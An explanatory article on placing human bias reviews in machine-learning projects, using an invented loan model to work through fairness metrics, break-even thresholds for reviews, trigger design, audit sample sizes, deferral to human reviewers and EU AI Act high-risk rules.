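# Human review for bias in machine-learning projects: where to place it, what should trigger it, and what it costs in speed

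## How machine-learning projects are built and where bias can be checked

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The result is called a model. A bank, for instance, can enter a loan applicant's details into a model and get an estimate of how likely that person is to repay. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models, and a model can treat one group of people worse than another without anyone intending it. "Bias" here means unfair treatment of that sort. It matters most legally when it involves a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

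Organisations try to catch bias with human checkpoints, where a person must look at a model, its data or its output before work continues. They can put a checkpoint almost anywhere in a project, but what the person can see varies greatly depending on where it is.

### One loan model from start to finish

Suppose a lender wants a model to decide applications for personal loans, and has three years of repayment records and twenty years of loan officers' decisions. The team first chooses a target, which is what the model will predict. The lender wants to know who will repay, but if the team picks the officers' decisions because there are more of them, the model will learn to imitate the officers, including any who were harder on women. A reviewer can catch this without any data by comparing the target's written definition with what the lender wants to know.

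Collecting more data from the same source does not fix biased labels. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) imagines an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles too often. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model that gives women low scores, but it doesn't help. His model was trained to predict other people's ratings of the candidates, and the added ratings have the same bias.

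The next step is data collection. If the lender gathers its examples through a phone app, it will have too few older and poorer customers, who are less likely to own a smartphone. A reviewer can detect this by comparing each group's share of the examples with its share of all applicants. Matching shares may not be enough, though. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of a perfectly representative sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for that group.

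The team then labels each past loan "repaid" or "defaulted" and removes broken records. Suppose branch staff used to forgive late payments by customers they knew, and recorded them as on time. Groups with fewer friends at the branch will look like worse payers than they are. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this measurement bias, and separates it from historical bias, where structural discrimination has produced a real difference in repayment. The two look identical in the lender's spreadsheet, so a reviewer has to find out how staff made the records, perhaps by checking a sample against bank statements.

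Feature choice means deciding which facts about an applicant the model may use. Leaving out race is not enough, because a postcode can act as a proxy, a variable that carries information about a protected attribute. US lenders have long looked for proxies, and Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about this work for *The Fair Lending Model*. Reviewers commonly first ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, then test whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute. Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, but these can still miss several harmless-looking variables that together reveal an applicant's protected group.

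In training, the computer fits a rule to the examples. A single rule may fit some people badly. For example, a short credit history may be a warning sign in a fifty-year-old but mean very little in someone who has just immigrated. A reviewer can compare alternative models at this stage. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked about this said their firms drop one variable at a time and retrain, though a few described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2% of the target. Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build the model, because they fear breaking the law against using it. One engineer described builders who were told to change a model but could not see the analysis that would have explained how.

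Evaluation tests the model on examples that the team held back from training. A model can be accurate overall but do poorly on a small group, so the reviewer should ask for results by group. Before release, someone must choose a cut-off, the estimated chance of repayment above which the lender approves a loan. A cut-off chosen for profit alone may fall where many applicants from one group are clustered. A reviewer can check for this by comparing each group's approvals at several cut-offs.

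Once the model is in use, loan officers may read its scores in ways its builders never planned, such as giving some borderline applicants a generous second look but not others. Reviewers can check for this by breaking down overrides, the human decisions that depart from the model's recommendation, by group. During monitoring and retraining, the lender knows whether people repay only if it lent to them, so the new data leaves out good borrowers whom the model wrongly rejected. A reviewer who compares successive versions of the training data may notice a group shrinking.

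Researchers have paid uneven attention to these stages. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) sorted 95 studies and found six on problem definition, 31 on model development, and 34 on monitoring and retraining. The last figure overstates the attention given to that stage, since most of the 34 also appear in the paper's list of work on testing, and only nine of the 95 concern maintenance. These counts show where researchers worked, and bias need not arise in the same proportions.

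The stage at which a reviewer finds a problem also limits how it can be fixed. Engineers can change the data, the training or the finished model's outputs. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes changing the training as powerful but hard to fit into an existing project, because it means modifying the model itself. A lender that bought its model from a vendor may be able to change only the outputs. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) describes output correction as the option for people without access to the training data or process.

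### Measuring a difference between groups

Say the lender receives 1,000 applications in a month and its model sorts them as follows. The table shows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 420 | 180 |
| Would repay, rejected | 60 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 30 | 20 |
| Would default, rejected | 90 | 140 |
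| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

The selection-rate ratio, which lenders call the adverse impact ratio, is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate for the most favoured group. For example, if a model approves 450 of 600 applicants in group A (75%) and 200 of 400 in group B (50%), group B's ratio is 50 ÷ 75, or about 0.67.

The error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model is wrong. The model is wrong about 90 people in group A (15%) and 80 in group B (20%), a gap of five percentage points. The gap is larger, 12.5 points, for each kind of error measured separately. Among people who would repay, the model rejects 60 of 480 in group A (12.5%) and 60 of 240 in group B (25%). Among people who would default, it approves 30 of 120 in group A (25%) and 20 of 160 in group B (12.5%). Its mistakes tend to help group A and hurt group B, so a reviewer should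 ask for the rate of each kind of error. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) argues that US fair-lending practice has focused too narrowly on approval and interest rates and overlooked differences in how accurately lenders predict.

The usual benchmark for the lowest acceptable ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring. The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment-discrimination law, included it in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender's ratio of 0.67 is below this threshold, and it would have to approve 240 people in group B instead of 200 to reach 0.8.

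The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the EEOC guidelines contain exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. If a firm hires four of six men and three of six women, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 1. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Approval rates of 98% and 96% give a ratio of 0.98, although one group is rejected at twice the rate of the other. Under the guidelines, agencies would not usually expect an employer to examine the separate steps of a selection process whose overall result showed no adverse impact, so a skewed step could go unexamined if a later one offset it.

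The rule's legal standing is now in doubt, though its arithmetic remains useful regardless. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the federal employment-discrimination statute. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test for unintended disparities from its main credit-discrimination regulation, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). But Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the underlying lending statute as covering such disparities.

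Das and colleagues sort the other measures that compare groups into three families. Independence requires equal approval rates. Separation requires people with the same true outcome to have the same chance of approval whatever their group, which means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Sufficiency requires people who receive the same prediction to have the same likelihood of each outcome whatever their group, so approved borrowers in both groups repay equally often.

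In the table, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. Because these rates differ, a model that approves some defaulters cannot have equal rates of both kinds of error across the groups and also equal repayment rates among approved borrowers. Even a model that made no errors would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. A reviewer must therefore choose which measure the lender should meet, knowing that the lender will miss another.

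The choice of measure depends partly on how much the reviewer trusts the labels. If branch staff misrecorded late payments in a biased way, every error rate will reflect that bias, because the team counts errors against those records. The selection-rate ratio does not use the labels, so it avoids this problem but cannot distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

### Reviewing a project and overseeing a decision

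In a project review, people check the whole system during development or before a release. In decision oversight, people check single outputs of a running system, such as the decision on one loan or one job applicant. People call both "human in the loop", which makes it easy to cite evidence about one in support of the other. For example, an experiment in which loan officers miss a model's errors is weak evidence about whether a lawyer and a statistician reviewing the project a year earlier would have caught a badly chosen prediction target.

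Reviewers who read individual cases and reviewers who compare group totals catch different problems. Suppose a loan officer reviews the 350 people whom the invented model rejects each month and recognises every good borrower among them. She finds 60 in group A and 60 in group B, and could reasonably conclude that the model is even-handed. A reviewer has to divide those counts by the number of good borrowers in each group, 480 in A and 240 in B, to see that the model rejects good borrowers twice as often in group B. But the officer can notice that an applicant's income is missing a zero, which a table of totals would not show.

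A project reviewer can ask for a new target, new data or a different cut-off. The officer can change the outcome for one applicant, but the same model will still assess the next similar applicant. A project review may delay a release by weeks, but only once per version. If the officer spends ten minutes on every rejection, she uses about 58 hours a month for as long as the model runs.

Decision oversight is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against the evidence or one's own judgement. Suppose the officer has a recent payslip showing that an applicant's salary has doubled, but the model has used last year's figure and recommends rejection. If she rejects the application because of the model's recommendation, she is showing automation bias. Following the model when she has no better information is not automation bias and may be sensible. A high rate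 of agreement between officers and a model is therefore poor evidence of automation bias unless we also know how often the model was right.

A checkpoint of either kind is a gate if it blocks the next stage until the project passes it, but many reviews lack that power. At several of the lenders covered in Black and colleagues' interviews, the fair-lending team gave advice, and an executive could reject a fairer model as too costly and accept the legal risk of releasing the original.

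Some models and cases need more scrutiny than others, so organisations use triggers, which are stated conditions that send a project or a case to human review. A selection-rate ratio below 0.8 could trigger a project review, and a score close to the cut-off could send one application to an officer. Early in a project there are no results to measure, so a trigger has to be based on the model's purpose. Lenders do this with risk ratings and test models more deeply if they affect consumers more directly. Laws have their own definitions of high risk.

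A trigger for human review can also contain the bias it is meant to detect. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that one institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with past rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. If staff recorded those past defaults unfairly, a model that reproduces that unfairness will pass.

An organisation that wants people to check for bias therefore has to decide at which stages of a model's life cycle they should look, under what conditions a project or a case should go to them, and how much delay the check is worth.

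## The theory of when a review is worth its delay

A project review costs money whether or not it finds anything, because it takes reviewers' time and delays the release. The organisation gains only if the project has a problem and the reviewers find it. A short formula shows how likely a problem has to be for a review to be worth its cost.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that a project has a serious fairness problem and s the chance that a review finds it. Finding it avoids a loss of B. Every review takes c in reviewer time and delay. Reviewers also object to a sound project with probability q, and the team then loses r looking for a fault that does not exist.

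On average a review then gains p × s × B and costs c + (1 − p) × q × r. Setting the gain above the cost and collecting the terms that contain p shows that a review pays when

p > (c + qr) / (sB + qr)

The figures in this example are invented and in thousands of dollars. An undetected problem costs B = 400, and reviewers find 60% of problems (s = 0.6). A review costs c = 37, of which 12 is staff time and 25 is the cost of delaying the release by two and a half weeks at 10 a week. Reviewers wrongly object to one sound project in ten (q = 0.1), which costs r = 30 each time. The threshold is (37 + 3) ÷ (240 + 3), or about 16%. Halving either B or s would raise it to about 33%.

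The same inequality gives the longest delay worth accepting. If 10% of projects like this one have a problem, a review is worth at most 21.3, and staff time uses 12 of that. The remaining 9.3 covers just under a week of delay. If the chance of a problem were 31%, the lender could accept six weeks. At 3%, the review would not be worth the staff time even if it caused no delay.

Doctors have used a rule of this form for decades. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should test for it, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the calculation for tuberculosis. If the test itself carries no risk or expense, its threshold is the same as the one above with c = 0. The test's sensitivity replaces s, its false positive rate replaces q, the benefit of treating a sick patient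 replaces B, and the harm of treating a healthy one replaces r.

The medical version also has an upper threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. A project team can't easily do the same, because it can't fix a fault it hasn't found. The closest equivalent is to drop the model. If dropping the invented lender's model would lose 150 in business value, that is still better than reviewing it once the chance of a problem exceeds about 70%.

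Higher stakes lower the threshold for testing in medicine, as they do for bias review. De Rooij and colleagues report estimates from South African clinicians treating patients with HIV. For a stable inpatient with possible tuberculosis, testing was worthwhile if the probability of the disease was above 8.2%. For an unstable inpatient, who could die if left untreated, the threshold was 0.08%.

People who set such thresholds by intuition may put them far from the calculated value. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, most physicians said they would not treat for tuberculosis below a probability of 20 to 50%, while calculations put the threshold at around 2 or 3%. One explanation is that the doctors gave more weight to harm they caused than to harm they allowed. Treating tuberculosis is very different from releasing software, but managers could make a similar mistake with reviews,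 since they are answerable for a late release and may never hear about an unfair model.

Averages can also mislead when probabilities and utilities are linked, as they may well be in machine-learning projects. *The threshold model revisited* treats this case separately from the one where they are independent. Suppose half of a firm's projects have a 5% chance of a problem that would cost 100, and half have a 15% chance of one that would cost 700. Based on the averages, 10% and 400, the firm would review nothing. But the threshold for the second group is 9.5%, so the firm should review every project in that group and none in the first.

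### Triggers as screening tests

If all projects were alike, including in their chance of a problem, either every review would be worth its delay or none would be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and may need a person's approval for each. If each unreviewed action does the same expected harm, the operator should review every action when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise none. Reviewing only some actions is best when errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. In an example where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

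A trigger sorts projects into groups with different chances of a problem, which is another reason to review only some of them. Like a medical screening test, it has its own rates of missed problems and false alarms, separate from those of the reviewers.

Suppose the lender has 100 projects and 10 of them have a problem. Reviewing all 100 would gain 2,400 but cost 3,700 for the reviews and 270 for false alarms, a net loss of 1,570. Suppose instead that a trigger catches 80% of the problem projects and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, sending 8 bad projects and 18 sound ones to review. Almost 31% of the flagged projects have a problem, well above the 16% threshold, and reviewing these 26 produces a net gain of 904. The next table compares this trigger with alternatives, using the same invented costs.

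| Policy | Projects reviewed | Problem projects among them | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100 | 10 | −1,570 |
| Loose trigger (catches 90%, wrongly flags 40%) | 45 | 9 | 387 |
| Middle trigger (catches 80%, wrongly flags 20%) | 26 | 8 | 904 |
| Strict trigger (catches 60%, wrongly flags 10%) | 15 | 6 | 858 |
| 26 projects picked at random | 26 | 2.6 on average | −408 |

Moving from the strict trigger to the middle one adds 11 reviews and finds 2 more bad projects. That rate, 18%, is just above the threshold, so the change gains a little. Loosening the trigger again adds 19 reviews but finds only one more bad project, a rate of 5%, and loses 517. The lender should therefore judge a looser trigger by the extra projects it would send to review, because the average over all flagged projects can stay above the threshold even when the rate among the extra ones is below it.

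Even with the best of these policies, the middle trigger, the lender finds only about five of the ten bad projects. The trigger misses two, and the reviewers miss about three of the eight they see. The table assumes that reviewers work equally well whatever their load, but alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore frequent alarms, could lower s as the trigger loosens.

### Whose loss counts

So far B has included everyone's losses. But much of the harm from an unfair loan model falls on the applicants it wrongly rejects, and the lender may not count that harm. Suppose only 40 of the 400 falls on the lender. A review then gains the lender at most 0.6 × 40 = 24, less than the 37 it costs. The lender would lose money even by reviewing a project that was certain to have a problem, so a more accurate trigger would not help.

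This is the economic case for outside rules. A regulator can order reviews or make undetected problems more expensive for the lender. The lender would benefit from reviewing the 26 flagged projects only if its loss from an undetected problem rose from 40 to about 212. If the regulator discovered only half of such problems, the fine for each one discovered would have to be about 340.

An order to review every project would still lose 1,570 with everyone's losses included. Legislators therefore need triggers as much as firms do.

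### Where to place the review

Suppose the lender could also hold a short meeting about each project's target before work on the data begins. The meeting costs 8 and finds 30% of problems. It raises a false alarm on 10% of sound projects, and each false alarm costs 10. The meeting breaks even when about 7% of projects have a problem, and holding it for all 100 projects would gain 310.

Adding this meeting to the middle trigger would lower the total gain from 904 to about 700, because the later reviews would have found many of the same problems. A quick early check is worth adding mainly when it can find problems that later reviews can't. For example, if three of the ten problems are badly chosen targets that never show up in tables of results, the total gain is only 328 with the triggered reviews alone and about 700 with the meeting added.

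A team that checks each stage separately can also miss a gap that builds up across stages. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. A fraud filter lets through 800 from group A and 680 from group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.85. A credit model then approves 400 of the 800 (50%) and 289 of the 680 (42.5%), again a ratio of 0.85. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but 40% of group A and 28.9% of group B end up with loans, a ratio of 0.72. For the whole process to reach 0.8, two equally skewed stages would each need a ratio of about 0.89, and three would each need about 0.93.

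*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves more generally that components that are each fair alone can form an unfair system. The paper mostly uses individual fairness, which requires that two people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. In one example, a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for a single advertising slot on a web page.

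Suppose the job advertiser bids half the time for each of two equally qualified people. The household-goods advertiser, which always wins when both bid, bids 80% of the time for a new parent and 20% of the time for the other person. The new parent sees the job advertisement 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5), and the other person sees it 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). A reviewer who examined only the job advertiser's bids would find nothing wrong.

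One of their repairs is to pick an advertiser at random and let only that one decide whether to use the slot. With even odds, each person would see the job advertisement 25% of the time, but the slot would be empty more often.

Measures that compare groups have a similar problem. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. The average is 75% in both groups. If everyone applies twice, the chance of at least one acceptance is 93.75% in group B and 87.5% in group A. Two lenders could therefore each approve both groups at the same rate and still leave one group less likely to get a loan from either lender. How much this gap matters is debatable, because the second application brings everyone's chances closer together.

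Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot reliably show whether a system is fair, because skewed components can sometimes offset each other. An organisation that can make only one measurement should measure the outcome that matters to the people affected, at the end of the process. The EEOC guidelines take this bottom-line approach.

The theorems show that fair components can combine into an unfair system, but not how often this happens. They also don't imply that a team must correct every component. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studies systems that fetch documents and then have a language model write an answer from them, cites Dwork and Ilvento's result and argues that correcting one component can be enough if the final output is what matters. All of its reductions in unfairness came from changing the reranker, which orders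 the fetched documents. It avoided correcting the fetching step because later steps cannot recover a document left out there. Similarly, a lender's later steps cannot recover applicants whom a fraud filter has turned away.

Measuring bias in a finished model does not tell a team what to repair. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue for a pipeline-aware approach. When a model treats a group badly, the team lists the choices that might have caused this, from the target to how staff use the output, then tries alternatives and measures again. They contrast this with the common habit of adjusting a finished model until one fairness measure looks acceptable, which can hide the cause.

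Their main example shows how much time an unfocused search can take. In 2020 the US lender Upstart agreed with the civil-rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to an investigation of its lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then trained versions of the model with different combinations of variables to look for a fairer one. They found one that performed somewhat worse, but by then Upstart had updated its model. Black, Naidu and colleagues think tools for tracing the cause across the whole pipeline might have found a better model sooner, but no one has rerun the search to check.

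Tracing causes is hard even for people with training. The same authors gave a 45-minute lecture on how each stage of a project can cause harm to 37 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine-learning course. Groups then had half an hour to explain a harm in a field of their choice. One group blamed disparities against Black families in child-welfare assessments on the tool having only three racial categories, which could not plausibly have caused them. Several groups proposed human oversight without considering the consequences of giving people the final say. The students had little time, so the exercise probably understates what professional reviewers can do. But it suggests that a review needs a method as well as qualified people, or s will be low.

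### How many cases an alarm needs

A common automatic trigger compares the model's error rates between groups and starts a review if they differ. With few cases, chance can hide a real gap or create a false one. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real gap, and statisticians usually aim for 80%.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the formula. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is

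(1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the two variances) ÷ gap²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. An error rate e has a variance of e × (1 − e). For error rates of 10% and 15%, the variances are 0.09 and 0.1275 and the gap is 0.05, so the lender needs about 680 cases per group to detect the difference. With 100 cases per group, the power is only about 19%, so the trigger would miss about four out of five real gaps of this size.

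Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Some measures need more data because they use only some of the cases. The rate at which a model rejects good borrowers, for example, uses only the applicants who would have repaid. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many cases to compare a measure of this sort as to compare rates of favourable predictions.

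Collecting enough cases also takes longer when a group is small. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and has the 15% error rate, the lender needs about 415 cases from that group, which takes more than eight months at 1,000 applications a month. The lender must then wait to learn who repaid.

The number of cases per group has a large effect on the trigger's value. Suppose each of the lender's ten problem projects has a gap of 10% against 15%. With 680 cases per group, the alarm catches eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound projects, and reviewing the flagged projects gains 1,444. With 100 cases per group, the gain falls to about 206. If the alarm sounds with the smaller sample, the chance of a problem rises from 10% to about 30%, still enough to justify a review. If it doesn't sound, the chance falls only to a little under 9%, so a team should not treat the lack of an alarm as a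 clean result.

A plain cut-off, with no statistical test, has the opposite weakness. Suppose a trigger fires whenever the selection-rate ratio falls below 0.8, and a model truly approves 20% of each of two groups. With 100 applicants per group, chance alone would set off the trigger about 40% of the time. If the true approval rate were 50% for both groups, it would go off about 11% of the time. The 0.8 threshold also has no special standing outside the law it came from. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies the ratio to eight datasets and, outside lending, treats it as a convention among researchers, not a test of compliance.

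Testing many groups adds false alarms. If a team tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the 5% level and none has a real gap, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers a way to flag many overlapping groups while controlling such errors. It searched data on 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, for groups whose false positive rates were at least five percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which suggests that the known disparity for African-American defendants is concentrated among the young and that young people of other races share it.

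Some groups are too small for any test to determine whether a difference in outcomes is due to chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates what share of a group of a given size must get the unfavourable outcome for the difference to be statistically significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) added a gap of 15 percentage points to its data and counted how often its method could confirm it. The method succeeded in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the group and about 95% with 120.

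It recommends treating a group below this limit as unresolved, and looking at other evidence if there is reason to suspect harm. This includes the features the model uses, how a protected attribute could affect the outcome, and how staff work in practice. People have to gather and judge most of this evidence, so a sensible trigger would also send a project to human review when a group is too small to test and the stakes are high.

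### Passing uncertain cases to people

The break-even rule also applies to decision oversight, where it helps determine which individual cases a person should see. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version for fields that a computer reads from financial documents. Reviewing a field is worthwhile if the chance that the computer is wrong exceeds the reviewer's error rate plus the ratio of the review's cost to the loss from an error. For example, if the reviewer is wrong 15% of the time, a review costs $10 and a wrong decision costs $200, a review is worthwhile when the model has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If a wrong decision cost only $11, the threshold would exceed 100%, so no review would be worthwhile.

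The simplest way to apply this is to use the model's confidence. The lender can approve automatically above one score, reject automatically below another, and send the cases in between to an officer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, if the lender can review only a fixed number of cases and both kinds of error cost the same, the best cases to send are those with scores nearest 0.5. However, its calculation assumes that the reviewer removes all of the model's expected error. If an officer does no better than the model on the hardest cases, reviewing them would not reduce errors.

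*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, a method that accounts for the person's weaknesses. Earlier methods gave the model a fixed penalty during training for each case it passed to a person. Learning to defer replaces this with the error the person would make on that case. If the person is equally reliable on every case, the two methods are equivalent. But if a doctor is worse than the model at recognising a rare type of skin cancer, the model should keep those cases even when it is unsure of them. The method also penalises gaps between groups in each kind of error, calculated on the final decisions of the model and person together.

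Madras and colleagues tested the method on data about reoffending and patients' health. In place of people, they used a second model that had some extra information and that they could make biased or unreliable on purpose. On the reoffending data, the simulated person was wrong 24% of the time and the model alone 29%. When the simulated person was strongly biased, the system compensated by changing how often it deferred for each group. When the simulated person was erratic about younger defendants, the system deferred fewer of those cases, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated person alone.

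These experiments show that the method works if the developers know how the person errs. Real officers may be harder to predict, and their habits can change. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that the method requires data on each person's group when the system is in use, and proposes an alternative for medical images that does not. This requirement is an obstacle in lending because many lenders keep such data away from their models. Newer deferral methods may leave out fairness altogether. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states that its method has no fairness constraint, and warns that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could reveal applicants' demographic details.

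Uncertainty is only a rough guide to where a person can help. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) ranks cases by how much a person's likely response would improve the final decision, and tests this with budgets for reviewing 5% to 50% of cases. A loan officer may know something about an applicant that the model doesn't, but if the loan would go ahead either way, her time is better spent on another case. In some of the paper's tests, choosing the cases closest to the decision threshold was hard to beat.

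### When deferral widens the gap between groups

Sending a model's uncertain cases to people can widen the accuracy gap between groups on the cases the model still decides, even though it seems a natural way to protect groups the model handles poorly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They used models trained on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts, let each model answer only when its confidence was above a threshold, and gradually raised the threshold. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose every time. On a language task, when the models answered half of the cases, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell.

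This happens because a model can be confidently wrong about a group. One of the models was meant to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It will then be confidently wrong about untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, and a confidence threshold will not send their X-rays to a doctor.

An invented example shows how the numbers work. Each group has 100 applicants.

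| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model confident and right | 60 | 30 |
| Model confident and wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Model unsure and right | 20 | 30 |
| Model unsure and wrong | 15 | 20 |

If the model decides every case, it is right for 80% of group A and 60% of group B. If it skips low-confidence cases, it is right for 60 of the 65 it still decides in group A, or 92%. In group B it is right for 30 of 50, which is still 60%. The accuracy gap grows from 20 percentage points to 32.

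That comparison leaves out the cases that went to a person, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge the same omission in their results. If the officer decides 80% of the deferred cases correctly in both groups, the final decisions are right for 88% of group A and 70% of group B, and the gap shrinks slightly to 18 points. If she decides only 60% of group B's deferred cases correctly, the gap grows to 28 points. So whether deferral helps the worse-served group depends on how well people judge that group's difficult cases, which experiments with reviewers have to measure.

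Jones and colleagues found that deferral worked much better on models that were already about equally accurate for every group. They produced these models with a training method that focuses on whichever group the model currently performs worst on, which requires knowing people's groups during training. This suggests that a project review should narrow the gap in accuracy before the team relies on officers to handle uncertain cases.

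Deferral also spreads delay unevenly. In the invented example, the officer reviews 35% of group A and 50% of group B. If her review takes five days, the average wait is 1.75 days in group A and 2.5 in group B. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an arrangement like this could count as indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010 unless the lender could show that it was a proportionate way to reduce errors. Groups with little data tend to get less certain predictions, so a neutral-looking threshold would send a larger share of their members into a slower process that depends on the individual officer.

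Sargeant and colleagues prefer instead to show the officer every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a warning, which keeps all applicants in the same process. But an officer might reject someone because of the warning, even though the model had recommended them for a loan with some doubt. They consider the warning legally safer but leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

Uneven deferral is common but not inevitable. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether school pupils will answer a question correctly and set them to decline about 20% of cases. The rate was 19–22% for every gender category but varied more by age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes declining to predict only when the data contradict both possible answers, instead of using confidence as the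 criterion, because confidence penalises small subgroups.

How a model selects cases for people to review can also change how well they judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of deferring cases to people on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up only about 3% of training examples. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. On other data, making a class scarcer in training increased its share of the deferred cases.

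They then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Each person got either an even mix or a set that was 90% one kind. People given mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% for people given an even mix. People given mostly non-smooth galaxies likewise did worse on the non-smooth ones. They probably expected a more balanced set and began to doubt their answers after a long run of the same one. The participants were not experts, and they were sorting kinds of galaxy rather than judging groups of people. Still, a loan officer whose queue consists almost entirely of good borrowers might start rejecting some of them for the same reason. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that their queue may be lopsided, but they did not test whether a warning helps.

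## The triggers that laws and organisations use

Legislators can't estimate the chance of a problem in every project, so they base triggers on facts that a team knows before it has any results, mainly the system's purpose and how much its output influences decisions. Laws and compliance records show which triggers exist and whether they lead to reviews, but seldom whether anyone received fairer treatment as a result.

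### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in most industries, sorts systems mainly by use. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product's safety equipment, or is itself a product such as a medical device, and EU product law already requires an outside body to check that product. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex III includes credit scoring, so the invented lender's model would be high-risk.

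The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not make the fraud filter in the earlier two-stage example high-risk. That filter turned away a larger share of group B than of group A before applicants reached the credit model.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only minor work in a listed area. A provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, can use the exemption if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

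- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves work that a person has already finished
- it looks for departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's judgement
- it prepares material for someone else's assessment

Software that copies details from scanned loan forms into a database would probably qualify. The provider makes this judgement and must document it.

The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability, health or finances. Without this rule, a supplier could call software that ranks job applicants for an employer "preparatory", because a recruiter makes the final choice. But a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 500 applications rejects the other 480 on the ranking alone.

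Once a system is high-risk, Articles 9 and 10 call for forms of project review. Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. Under Article 10, the provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

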